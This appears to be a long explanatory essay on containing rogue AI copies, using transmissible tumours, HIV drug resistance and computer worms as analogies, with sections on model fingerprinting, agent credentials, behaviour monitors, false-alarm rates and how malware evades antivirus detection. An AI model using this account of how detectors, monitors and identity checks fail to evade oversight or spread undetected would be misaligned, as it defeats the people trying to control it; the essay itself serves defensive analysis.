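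While the tumor is growing, only about 3% of its cells display MHC class I. The tumor also releases a signal that suppresses T cells and natural killer cells. After three to nine months, signals from immune cells inside the tumor seem to overcome this suppression, and MHC class I appears on about 31% of the tumor cells. The tumor then usually stops growing or shrinks. It rarely kills dogs, except for puppies and those with weak immune systems. Dogs whose immune systems have controlled the tumor are immune to reinfection.

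Late immune recognition usually saves the dog, but it gives the cancer months to spread to other dogs. Limiting contact between dogs has done more to reduce the disease across the population. *Canine Transmissible Venereal Tumor* reports that locally acquired cases have almost disappeared from Western European countries with strict control of dog populations, but the disease is still endemic in most low-income countries. In the growth model, immune recognition raises the removal rate *d*, and keeping dogs off the streets lowers *b*.

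Failures like these are rare. Biologists have documented contagious cancers in only 11 species, nine of them invertebrates, according to *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)*. The true number is probably higher.

### Are devils becoming resistant?

Storfer and colleagues now think the older of the two cancers is unlikely to drive devils to extinction, although early models predicted it would. Tumors have shrunk without treatment in a growing number of wild devils, and variants in three regions of the devil genome probably contribute to this. Devil populations have also changed genetically since the cancer arrived, in ways that suggest natural selection for resistance.

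The cancer also seems to be spreading more slowly. At the peak of its spread, each infected devil infected about 3.5 others, and the figure is now close to 1. Critics showed that the original calculation used too high a mutation rate. Storfer and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, reply that the decline remains after correction. Resistance may not explain all of the decline, because females now have smaller ranges that overlap less, so they have fewer chances to bite other devils.

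In a recent model of how devils and the cancer evolve together, devils survived for 50 generations, or about a century, in 77% of simulations. When the cancer also survived, the devil population recovered to only about 60% of its former size. In some places, the disease is still becoming more common. At Granville Harbour on the west coast, the share of devils with the disease rose from 15% in 2015 to 34% in 2022, according to *Boost or Bust*. The threat from the second cancer is still unknown.

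This kind of resistance spreads because animals without it die or have fewer offspring. A species can survive that way, but few people would accept a plan for containing AI that relied on the same process.

### Copying the thymus in software

In 1994 Stephanie Forrest, Alan Perelson and two colleagues proposed the negative selection algorithm, a way to detect changes to a file modeled roughly on how the thymus selects T cells. The program generates random strings of digits, discards any that match the normal file, and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches something in the file, the file must have changed. Unlike antivirus software that searches for known malicious code, this method needs no examples of the attacker.

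Take a file that consists of two blocks, 0010 and 1011, and say that two strings match if they agree in at least three neighboring positions. The program generates four candidates:

| Candidate | Comparison with the file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | First three digits agree with 0010 | Discard |
| 1010 | First three digits agree with 1011 | Discard |
| 0110 | No match | Keep |
| 1000 | No match | Keep |

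Suppose a virus changes the block 1011 to 1001. The detector 1000 matches its first three digits and raises the alarm. If the virus writes 1111 instead, neither detector matches, although a third detector, 0111, would have caught it.

But no detector can catch a change from 0010 to 0011. The first three digits of 0011 also appear at the start of 0010, and its last three also appear at the end of 1011. Any detector that matches 0011 would also match the original file, so the program would already have discarded that detector. Researchers call strings like 0011 holes.

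The method also needs far more computation for large files. Suppose a random candidate has a 1% chance of matching each block, independently of the others. With 100 blocks, about 37% of candidates (0.99^100) match none and can become detectors. With 1,000 blocks only about 0.004% do, so the program has to generate about 23,000 candidates, on average, to get one detector. Later researchers found faster ways to generate detectors, but the holes remain under this matching rule. The file also has to stay the same, because a legitimate update looks like an attack until the program makes new detectors.

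Security programs that watch how other programs behave have a similar problem. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1996 system that learned the short sequences of requests that programs normally made to the operating system. It could react to unfamiliar attacks, but a detector of this kind can also react to harmless programs that do something new. Schrom and colleagues compare these false alarms to autoimmunity.

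### Identifying a rogue copy of an AI model

The simplest way to identify a model is to compute a hash, a short code derived from all its weights. Identical copies have the same hash, and changing even one weight changes it. A hash therefore can't distinguish an unaltered stolen copy from the original, or identify a stolen copy once the thief has made a trivial change to its weights.

Model fingerprinting looks for features that survive such changes. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares statistical patterns in models' weights that are meant to persist through further training. It found evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE may derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei denied this, and similar patterns are weaker evidence of a model's origin than a record of its training.

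The owner can also plant a fingerprint in advance. In *EverTracer* (2025), researchers gave four open-weight models extra training on a chosen set of ordinary texts, such as news articles. The owner can later check whether a suspect model assigns those texts an unusually high probability. The check requires access to the suspect model's probabilities, which a thief has no reason to provide.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead identifies models by the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests. It reports high accuracy in tracing 76 modified models to their origins. Training a model to stop refusing would interfere with the pattern this method measures, though some trace might remain.

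All three methods, like a direct comparison of weights, can help show which model a copy came from, but not whether anyone is entitled to run it. The investigator also needs access to the suspect model, so somebody must already have noticed it.

An identifier for each AI agent would help others check whether it has permission to act. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the login standards websites already use so that an agent could present a signed credential showing whom it acts for and what it may do. The secret signing key would be separate from the weights, so someone who stole only the weights could not produce a valid credential. The issuer could also cancel the credential of an agent that misbehaved.

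Identifiers work only where somebody checks them. A website could turn away agents without a credential, but a rogue copy might steal one, pose as a human user or avoid sites that require one. The lack of a credential is also weak evidence that an agent is rogue, as long as many legitimate agents have none. If nearly all legitimate agents had one, defenders could treat its absence as suspicious, much as natural killer cells respond to cells that lack MHC class I.

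Defenders can also watch what a program does instead of checking what it is, which is closer to Matzinger's model. Warning signs might include copying model weights to an unfamiliar machine, deleting logs or renting servers for no known customer. Watching for these could catch a stolen copy even if it had a perfect fingerprint and a valid credential. But legitimate agents also move files and rent servers, and a rogue copy could do ordinary paid work for months before it did anything suspicious. Waiting for damage makes the evidence clearer but gives the copy time to spread, just as the slow immune response in dogs gives their contagious tumor time to spread.

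### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when rogue copies are rare. Suppose 10 million copies of AI models are running and 100 of them are rogue. A test detects 99% of rogue copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. (These numbers are invented, and no existing test is known to be this good.)

| | Rogue copies | Legitimate copies |
|---|---|---|
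| Running | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by one test | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 98 | about 10 |

After one test, the share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

If investigators spent an hour on each alarm, they would need about 10,000 hours, or five years of work for one person. If the test ran every day, they might face a new batch the next day. For half the alarms to be real, the test would have to flag only about one legitimate copy in 100,000.

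A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's, because about 91% of the copies that fail both are then rogue. Designers of intrusion detectors have used this idea, and Schrom and colleagues describe a system that copied the T cell's need for a second signal. In practice the errors may not be independent. An agent hired to test a company's security, for example, might wrongly fail both tests for the same reason.

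Defenders can also test fewer copies. Suppose payment records and complaints lead them to 10,000 copies, of which 50 are rogue. The same single test would then catch about 50 rogue copies and wrongly flag about 10 legitimate ones, though it would miss any rogue copies outside that group.

How much false alarms matter depends on what defenders do next. If they pause every flagged copy for a minute to check its credentials, 10,000 errors may be tolerable, since software can usually resume where it stopped. The same number could be unacceptable if they delete the copies, just as the immune system does lasting harm in type 1 diabetes by destroying the body's own insulin-producing cells. Even a pause could be unacceptable if some of the copies are helping to run a hospital.

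The test also misses one rogue copy in 100. If that copy can replicate, and the number of copies doubles every three days as in the earlier example, there will be 100 again in about 20 days. The new copies would probably share whatever feature let the first one pass, so the same test might miss most of them.

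## HIV and attackers that change faster than the defense

Defenders can manage with a test that misses some attackers if they improve it faster than the attackers change. The immune system improves its tests over the days and weeks of an infection, which is fast enough to clear measles but not HIV. Yet drugs keep HIV in check even though the drugs don't change.

### The timetable of an immune response

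T-cell receptors are largely random, so the body starts with very few T cells that fit a new virus, often fewer than one in 100,000. When a matching cell meets the virus, the cell starts dividing. If it divided every 12 hours, it would have about 16,000 descendants after a week.

B cells, which make antibodies, multiply in a similar way. Antibodies are proteins that stick to a virus, and neutralizing antibodies stick where they stop it from infecting cells. The first antibodies appear after a week or two and usually bind weakly. Over the following weeks, B cells in the lymph nodes mutate their antibody genes at roughly a million times the normal rate, and the cells whose antibodies bind best survive and divide. Some of their descendants remain for years as memory cells, which let the body respond to a second infection within days.

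The immune response is fast enough for measles. The rash appears about two weeks after infection, around the time the response takes effect, and most patients recover within another week or two. The virus barely changes during that time, so the antibodies still fit it at the end, and they still fit decades later. When measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, about 6,000 of the 7,800 inhabitants fell ill. The Danish physician Peter Panum found that none of the old people who had caught it in the previous outbreak, 65 years earlier, caught it again.

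Measles virus makes many copying errors too. It stays the same mainly because its surface proteins stop working properly if they change much.

### How quickly HIV changes

In an untreated patient, the amount of HIV in the blood can stay about the same for years because the body removes virus as fast as infected cells produce it. This steady level once suggested that the virus reproduced slowly, but it doesn't show how fast virus is being produced and removed. To measure that, Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (*HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, 1996) gave five patients ritonavir, a drug that makes new virus particles non-infectious, and tested their blood 15 times in a week. They used the rate at which virus levels fell to calculate how fast the body removed virus, and therefore how fast infected cells had been producing it before treatment.

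The patients had been producing an average of 10.3 billion virus particles a day, with individuals ranging from 0.4 billion to 32.1 billion. One generation of virus took about 2.6 days, so there were about 140 a year. The production figure is probably too low. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) puts the half-life of a free particle at about 45 minutes instead of six hours, which would raise daily production about eightfold.

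HIV also makes frequent errors when it copies itself. Perelson and colleagues used an estimate of 3.4 errors per 100,000 letters copied. The genome has about 10,000 letters, so roughly three copies in ten contain a new error. The virus makes billions of copies a day, so every possible single-letter change arises many times daily.

The virus also has a head start. Perelson and Ribeiro report that early in an infection, each infected cell infects about eight others and the amount of virus doubles every 0.65 days. At that rate, it would grow about three-million-fold in two weeks, before most of the antibody response has developed.

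### Antibodies that trail the virus

In 2003, research teams led by Xiping Wei and Douglas Richman showed that patients do make effective antibodies, but mostly against virus they no longer have. Both teams collected blood from patients over many months, starting soon after infection. From each sample, they took the gene for the virus's outer coat and built test viruses that carried that coat and could infect a cell only once. They then mixed these viruses with antibodies from different dates, which Richman's team did in a grid of virus dates against antibody dates. Antibodies typically blocked virus from earlier months much better than virus from the same blood sample.

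Wei's team reported in *Antibody neutralization and escape by HIV-1* (2003) that neutralizing antibodies appeared as early as 52 days after the first detectable antibodies to HIV. Resistant virus then completely replaced the sensitive virus, and further resistant populations followed. This is immune escape, in which a pathogen changes so that an existing immune response no longer recognizes it. Most of the mutations rearranged sugar molecules on the virus's coat, which kept antibodies out but still let the virus enter cells. When the researchers made the same changes in sensitive virus, it became resistant, so the mutations caused the resistance.

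*Characteristics of Envelope Genes in a Chinese Chronically HIV-1 Infected Patient* shows the lag in one person. Each figure below is the greatest dilution at which the patient's blood plasma still blocked half of infections, so a higher figure means stronger antibodies.

| Plasma taken | Against virus from July 2005 | Against virus from April 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Under 20 | Under 20 |
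| October 2005 | 135 | Under 20 |
| April 2006 | 384 | Under 20 |
| March 2008 | 396 | 89–328 |
| December 2009 | 997 | 603–1,541 |

(The July column gives the average for five viruses, and the April column gives the range for four.) In April 2006 the plasma could block virus from the previous July but not virus from the same day. The patient's plasma could block over 95% of a panel of 25 HIV strains, so the antibodies were not weak in general.

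HIV can escape antibodies with a single mutation. *Early Low-Titer Neutralizing Antibodies Impede HIV-1 Replication and Select for Virus Escape* (Bar, Tsao and colleagues, 2012) traced this escape in three patients. In one of them, plasma from day 111 blocked the original virus even when diluted about 1,400 times, but it blocked a mutant with one changed amino acid in the coat protein only when diluted no more than 38 times. By day 181 the patient's plasma blocked this mutant well, but viruses with changes elsewhere in the coat had taken over. Across the three patients, escape reduced the virus's ability to reproduce by 0 to 24%.

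That cost matters, as a model described by Perelson and Ribeiro shows. Let *k* be the rate at which the immune response kills the original virus, *r* the rate at which that virus multiplies, and *c* the fraction by which the escape mutation slows it. The ratio of mutant to original virus then grows in proportion to

e^((k − c × r) × t)

Suppose, with invented values, that *k* is 0.2 per day, *r* is 1 per day and *c* is 0.1. The ratio doubles every week, and a mutant that starts as one virus in 10,000 makes up half the population after about three months. If *c* is above 0.2, the mutant does not take over. A slow defense can therefore work if it attacks something the virus can't change without replicating much more slowly.

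Broadly neutralizing antibodies come close to doing this. They work against many strains because they bind to parts of the virus's coat that vary little. In the patient described in *Cooperation between Strain-Specific and Broadly Neutralizing Responses Limited Viral Escape*, mutants that evaded an early, narrow antibody response made up half the virus population within 7.5 weeks. The first mutation that helped the virus evade the later, broad response took 46 weeks to become as common, and escape was still incomplete three years after infection. But only a minority of patients make strong antibodies of this kind, usually after years of infection.

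### Why three drugs work when one fails

HIV escapes a single drug much as it escapes a narrow antibody. *Viral dynamics in human immunodeficiency virus type 1 infection* (Wei, 1995) describes a patient who took only nevirapine, a drug that blocks the enzyme HIV uses to copy itself. After 28 days, a mutant with one relevant change had replaced all the virus in the patient's plasma. According to *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*, nearly everyone who took the first HIV drugs had resistant virus within six months.

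Now suppose a patient takes three drugs together, and the virus needs a different mutation to resist each one. With 10 billion new viruses a day and 3 errors per 100,000 letters, the expected numbers of resistant viruses are:

- resistant to one given drug: 10¹⁰ × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 300,000 a day
- resistant to two: 10¹⁰ × (3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 9 a day
- resistant to all three: 10¹⁰ × (3 × 10⁻⁵)³ ≈ 0.0003 a day

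A virus that resists all three drugs would therefore arise about once every ten years.

That answer depends heavily on the inputs. The virus makes most of its errors when it infects a new cell, so it may be better to count newly infected cells, which Perelson and Ribeiro put at about 100 million a day. On the other hand, errors may be more common in patients than in laboratory cultures. *A step forward understanding HIV-1 diversity* reports an estimate, from patients' plasma, of 9.3 errors per 100,000 letters.

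| Copies per day | Errors per 100,000 letters | Resistant to two drugs, per day | Resistant to three, per day | Average wait for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3 | 9 | 0.0003 | 10 years |
| 100 million | 3 | 0.09 | 0.000003 | 1,000 years |
| 10 billion | 9.3 | 86 | 0.008 | 4 months |

All three rows also assume that the mutations appear in a single round of copying, but a virus with one mutation can survive and its descendants can acquire the others. Perelson and Ribeiro note that resistance is more likely to exist before treatment starts than to arise during it. If each resistance mutation slows reproduction by 10% per generation, viruses with one mutation become about ten times as common as new mutation alone would make them. Viruses with all three become 1,000 times as common, or about one every four days with the first row's inputs.

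The calculation therefore gives a poor estimate of how long a patient can expect to wait. Even after these corrections, each added drug makes fully resistant virus thousands of times rarer.

The drugs also stop partly resistant virus from spreading. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* explains that each drug should be strong enough on its own that an infected cell infects, on average, fewer than one other cell. Say each infected cell would infect eight others without treatment, and each drug blocks 95% of new infections. One drug lowers the average to 0.4, and three lower it to 0.001. If the virus resists one drug, the other two still hold the average to 0.02, so it dies out before many of its descendants can acquire a second mutation.

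### When the drugs fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the drugs fail independently. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* describes the simplest case, in which each drug attacks a different stage of the virus's life cycle and blocks its usual share of the infections the other misses. If one drug blocks 50% of infections and the other 60%, together they miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% and block 80%.

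If one mutation could instead defeat two of the three drugs, the virus would need only two mutations to resist all three. By the first calculation, nine such viruses would arise every day, so three drugs would protect the patient no better than two. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* explains that doctors avoid this by combining drugs for which resistance to one doesn't carry over to the others.

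The drugs also have to be present at the same time. If a patient took them one after another, the virus would need only one new mutation at each stage, and about 300,000 viruses a day would have it. Missed doses can have a similar effect, because some drugs leave the body sooner than others and the virus is then exposed only to those that remain. Perelson and Ribeiro add that drugs may not reach every tissue equally well, so in some places the virus may be exposed to only one of them.

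Even when the drugs work independently, the virus does not always have to acquire each resistance mutation separately. If two different viruses infect the same cell, a new particle can carry one genome from each. *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance* describes how the copying enzyme can then switch between the two genomes and produce a mixture. This can combine resistance mutations that arose in different viruses, but it can also separate mutations that were already together.

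### What slows a virus down

A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help the virus. *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1* reports that most mutations are neutral or harmful, and that natural selection constantly removes the harmful ones. *Turning up the volume on mutational pressure* reports that most HIV particles probably can't infect a cell because of faulty genes or faulty assembly.

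HIV therefore could not adapt much faster by making more errors. At 3 errors per 100,000 letters, about 74% of copies have no new mutations. At ten times that rate, only about 5% would have none, and many of the others would be damaged. Human cells even contain enzymes that add mutations to the virus's genetic material, as *Extremely High Mutation Rate of HIV-1 In Vivo* describes.

Mutations that help HIV in one setting can handicap it in another. In two large trials, researchers gave people VRC01, a single broadly neutralizing antibody, to prevent infection. Escape mutations appeared in about a third of the recipients who still caught a strain sensitive to the antibody, according to *VRC01 Selects Rare HIV Escape Mutations After Acquisition in Antibody-Mediated Prevention Trials*. The same mutations are rare in circulating HIV, which suggests that they make the virus less fit where the antibody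 is absent.

The virus also loses most of its variety when it passes to someone else. A patient may carry an enormous number of variants, but Perelson and Ribeiro report that about 80% of sexually transmitted infections start from a single virus. These infections have to build up variety again. This doesn't always help the new patient, because the virus that gets through may already resist a drug. Transmission is also uncommon, occurring in roughly one in 100 to one in 1,000 sexual acts with an infected partner.

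### Escape across a population

Influenza and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, usually evolve to escape immunity as they spread through the population. Most infections end within a week or two, which usually doesn't give the virus time to escape the immune response of the person it infects. But infection and vaccination leave millions of people immune to the current version, and a mutant that can infect those people has an advantage over that version.

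Vaccine makers respond to changing viruses by updating their vaccines. The World Health Organization recommends influenza strains each February for the following northern winter, because production takes about six months. If the virus changes during production, the vaccine matches it less well. The lag has been longer for SARS-CoV-2. The Omicron variant appeared in November 2021 with more than 30 changes in the protein that most vaccines target. Britain approved the first vaccine adapted to it in August 2022, but by then a later version of Omicron had already become dominant.

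The older vaccines still protected most people against severe illness. One likely reason is that T cells recognize many fragments of the virus, including some that had not changed. A mutant that avoids the antibodies can infect someone without overcoming the rest of the immune response.

Omicron may have come from an infection much more like HIV. One leading hypothesis is that it evolved in a person with a weakened immune system who stayed infected for months, which gave the virus time to accumulate changes under an immune response that could not clear it.

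### Winning with a slower defense

The first HIV drug reached patients in 1987, and triple therapy followed in 1995. In those eight years, the virus in a single untreated patient could go through more than 1,000 generations. Drug development was far slower than the virus's evolution, but triple therapy could still contain the virus because it was very unlikely to become resistant to all three drugs at once.

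That works because the virus gets almost no benefit from passing only one barrier. By the first calculation, a virus needs about 37 trillion copies, on average, to produce one with three particular mutations. With the same odds per try, an attacker that could test changes against one barrier at a time and keep each one that worked would need about 33,000 tries per barrier, or 100,000 in all. An attacker able to work out what to change, as an AI system might, could need fewer still.

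A defense can therefore contain an attacker that is faster at every step, if the attacker searches blindly and the barriers are independent and all in place at once.

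## Slammer, Conficker and the containment of computer worms

HIV changes quickly but usually takes months or years to pass from one person to the next. A computer worm, by contrast, can reach most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within minutes, but it gains no new methods unless a programmer writes them. Worms lie between pathogens and rogue AI because they copy themselves digitally, as an AI system could, but can't think.

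### Slammer

Shortly before 5:30 a.m. UTC on January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading among computers that ran Microsoft's database program, SQL Server. SQL Server copied incoming messages into memory without checking their length. A message that was too long overwrote the neighboring memory, and the computer then ran whatever instructions the message contained. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

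Slammer was only 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single message. An infected computer sent this message to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an average of about 4,000 messages a second per infected computer. Nearly all the copies went to addresses with no vulnerable computer.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of computers infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red, a large worm of 2001, took 37 minutes to double. At its early pace, Slammer would have spread from one computer to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but it took about ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable computers. After three minutes its own traffic had filled many network connections, so the copies were competing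 for bandwidth, and later it ran short of new targets. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses. The true number was higher, because an error in Slammer's random number generator kept many copies from ever probing the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

Defenders' efforts did almost nothing to stop Slammer from spreading. Within an hour, many networks were blocking the port, or numbered channel, that it used. This relieved the congestion, but by then Slammer had infected almost every computer it could. Blocking was unusually easy because little important traffic used that port. If Slammer had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it would have cut people off from websites.

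Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but the congestion it caused led to canceled flights and put some cash machines out of service. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm could stop sending copies once it had infected every machine it could. Defenders might then need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines.

### The growth equation

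The simple growth model assumed that each attacker keeps producing new ones at a constant rate *b*. For a worm, *b* falls as it runs out of computers to infect. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study of how to contain worms, borrow an equation from epidemiology that takes this into account:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here *i* is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, di/dt is how fast that share is growing, and 1 − *i* is the share still uninfected. The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable computers that one infected computer reaches per second. At first almost every vulnerable computer is uninfected, so growth is exponential at the rate β. It is fastest when half are infected and then slows down. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

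i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable computers. For a worm that picks addresses at random,

β = r × N / 2³²

where *r* is the number of addresses each infected computer probes per second, N is the number of vulnerable computers, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible internet addresses under the system then in use.

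With Slammer's 4,000 probes a second and N = 75,000 vulnerable computers, β is about 0.07 per second. The early doubling time, ln(2)/β, is then about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. The two would match if N were about 87,500.

The formula for β shows why patching helps even people who haven't patched. If half of the owners install a patch before the worm appears, N, the number of computers it can infect, is halved, and the number of infected computers takes twice as long to double. But a faster worm can make up for a smaller N. Before Slammer, experts thought that a program running on fewer than about 20,000 computers was fairly safe from worms, because random probes would seldom find a vulnerable computer. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect all 20,000 in under an hour.

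The equation has no term for removal, which is realistic for the first hours of an outbreak. During the Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days for most owners of infected computers to fix the flaw.

### How fast and how widely defenders must react

Moore and colleagues then simulated defenses against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers and 10 probes a second. They compared blocking all traffic from addresses known to be infected with filtering out any message that contains the worm's code. They ran each simulation at least 100 times and used a result close to the worst, because a worm that happens to find vulnerable computers early spreads much faster than average.

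With every network taking part, address blocking kept the worm below 1% of vulnerable computers only when defenders blocked each newly infected computer within 20 minutes. This limit follows from the equation, since with these numbers an infected computer needs an average of 2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, to find its first victim. If defenders block infected computers sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out, as a disease does when hospitals isolate patients early enough.

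Filtering by content gave defenders two hours, because one sample of the worm was enough to block every copy. But the time available shrinks as worms get faster. To keep infections below 10% when a worm sends 100 probes a second, defenders had 18 minutes with filtering and 3 minutes with address blocking. If the filtering figure is scaled to Slammer's speed and number of targets, filtering would have had to start everywhere within about two minutes. No human team could respond that fast, so the defense would have to be automatic.

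Containment would also have to cover nearly the whole internet. In a more realistic simulation, the Code Red-like worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers within a day, even though the networks of three-quarters of internet customers began filtering it after two hours. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers instead kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through them. Against a worm ten times as fast, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because about 1% of the routes between vulnerable computers bypassed their filters.

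Content filtering works only if the copies look alike. If every copy had a different form, defenders would need a separate filter for each one, which would be no better than blocking addresses one by one. For the Code Red-like worm, the defenders' time limit would fall from two hours to 20 minutes.

The simulations describe the internet of 2001, when many more computers accepted unsolicited connections, so the exact figures no longer apply. Containing a worm probably still requires a fast and nearly universal response.

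### Conficker

Slammer was over before anyone could respond, but Conficker's author and its opponents had months to react to each other. On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw in Windows. Conficker appeared four weeks later and spread through that flaw. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a US-funded study of the response, one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

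Conficker built a botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one controller. Earlier botnet controllers sent instructions from a few fixed web addresses, which defenders could shut down. Conficker used a formula to generate 250 new domain names every day, and each infected computer checked them for instructions. The worm's author could run the same formula and had to register only one of that day's names to reach every computer, while defenders had to block all 250.

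Researchers worked out the formula and began registering the names first. At first, a small company called Support Intelligence registered 500 names a day at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). In February 2009, Microsoft, several security companies and the organizations that manage domain names formed a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, to take over the job. Registering a name let defenders count the infected computers that contacted it, but they could not control those computers because Conficker accepted only instructions that carried its author's digital signature.

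Conficker's author had meanwhile released a second version, which could also spread through USB drives and guess weak passwords. Soon after the coalition formed, a third version appeared. From April 1, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, such as .com or the codes of individual countries. The coalition had less than three weeks to get organizations around the world to cooperate, and some refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale, because the worm's author could lengthen the list far more easily than the defenders could block it.

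Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If the worm's author managed to register one name, about 1% of the computers would contact it that day, or 10,000 out of a million. But the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, so reaching a few of them might be enough to spread an update.

The coalition made small mistakes twice in March, and Conficker's author upgraded nearly a million computers to the new version. In April, some of these installed a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with that scheme. The botnet never did anything worse, although experts had feared an attack on the internet itself. The coalition probably deserves much of the credit, but the Rendon Group notes that the author did not seem to be trying as hard as possible. Publicity may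 also have scared the author off.

Cleaning the infected computers was much less successful. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used connection records to show that nearly a million computers were still trying to contact the blocked names six years on, long after the attackers had abandoned them. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but these did not visibly speed up the work. Infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an old version of Windows. Trend Micro, a security company, counted more than 2.5 million infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017). That may be a count of detections over the year, while Asghari and colleagues estimated how many computers were infected at one time.

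The coalition therefore contained the harm without removing the worm from most infected computers, because those computers could do little new without instructions from the worm's author. Copies of a rogue AI could decide for themselves what to do next, so cutting their communications would hinder them but not stop them.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, two worms damaged far more data than Slammer or Conficker had. Both used an attack tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that exploited a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw.

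North Korea's WannaCry started spreading on May 12. It encrypted files on about 230,000 computers, including some in British hospitals, and demanded a ransom. Before encrypting anything, the worm looked up a long, meaningless domain name and stopped if it got an answer. A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, saw that nobody owned the name and registered it to track the infections, not knowing that this would halt the attack. The programmers may have intended the check to show whether an analyst was studying the worm, since some test systems answer every request.

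*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that this accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after about seven hours, and estimates that the worm still caused about $1 billion in damage. The kill switch was mostly luck and would have been easy to leave out. Modified versions with a different domain name or no check appeared within days.

NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread from there to international companies. It used the NSA tool but also collected passwords from each infected computer and tried them on others. One unpatched computer could therefore infect patched ones on the same network. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $10 billion and think either worm could have caused about $100 billion with modest changes.

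### How antivirus software works

The oldest kind of antivirus software searches for signatures. A signature is a series of bytes that appears in a known malicious program and, as far as the antivirus company can tell, in no harmless one. The company finds a signature in a sample of the malware and sends it to customers, whose computers search their files for it. This method can't protect the first victims, but it works well against malware whose copies are all identical, as Slammer's were.

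Malware can avoid matching a signature by encrypting each copy differently. If the signature is the bytes 12, 40 and 7, one copy might add 5 to each and store 17, 45 and 12, while the next adds 9 and stores 21, 49 and 16. Neither copy contains the original signature. But each copy also needs a short routine that reverses the change, and antivirus software can look for that routine. Polymorphic malware therefore varies the routine too, for example by adding instructions that do nothing. Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole program in each copy.

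Antivirus software can look for encrypted malware by running a suspicious file briefly in a simulated computer. Once the file has decrypted itself, the usual signature may appear in the simulated memory. Malware can try to evade this test by checking for signs of simulation or waiting until the test is likely to be over.

Behavior monitoring identifies malicious programs by what they do, regardless of what their code looks like. Ransomware has to overwrite the victim's files, so a monitor can stop any unfamiliar program that rewrites hundreds of files in a minute. The victim may lose some files before the monitor reacts, and the monitor may stop a legitimate backup program.

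False alarms can do serious damage. In April 2010, an update from the antivirus company McAfee mistook an essential part of Windows XP for a virus and disabled thousands of computers, including some in hospitals. Most products now combine several methods, so malware has to get past all of them.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first academic experiments with computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Here a virus means any program that spreads copies of itself.

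Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect detector, D, which always gives an answer. We can then write a program P that runs D on P itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D answers that P is a virus, P does nothing and stops.
- If D answers that P is harmless, P spreads.

D raises a false alarm in the first case and misses a virus in the second, so a perfect detector can't exist. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop running.

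The proof shows that every detector makes at least one mistake, but not that it makes many. A detector could be wrong about P and still recognize every virus that people actually meet. A defender can also choose which mistakes to make. For example, a phone that runs only approved apps will reject many harmless programs, but it doesn't have to work out what an unknown program would do. A monitor that stops a program once it starts to spread doesn't need to predict the program's behavior either.

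A skilled attacker can exploit a detector's remaining mistakes. Malware writers often test a program against popular antivirus products and alter it until none of them detects it. This is easier for an attacker who can run the detector as often as he likes, so it helps to keep part of the detector on the defender's servers.

### Why large worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti use a list of major worms compiled by Tom Johansmeyer, who researches the costs of cyberattacks. The list includes only worms that hit a significant number of companies and caused damage that at least one public source put above $800 million.

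| Years | Major worms |
|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 13 |
| 2005–2010 | 2 |
| 2011–2016 | 0 |
| 2017–2023 | 2 |

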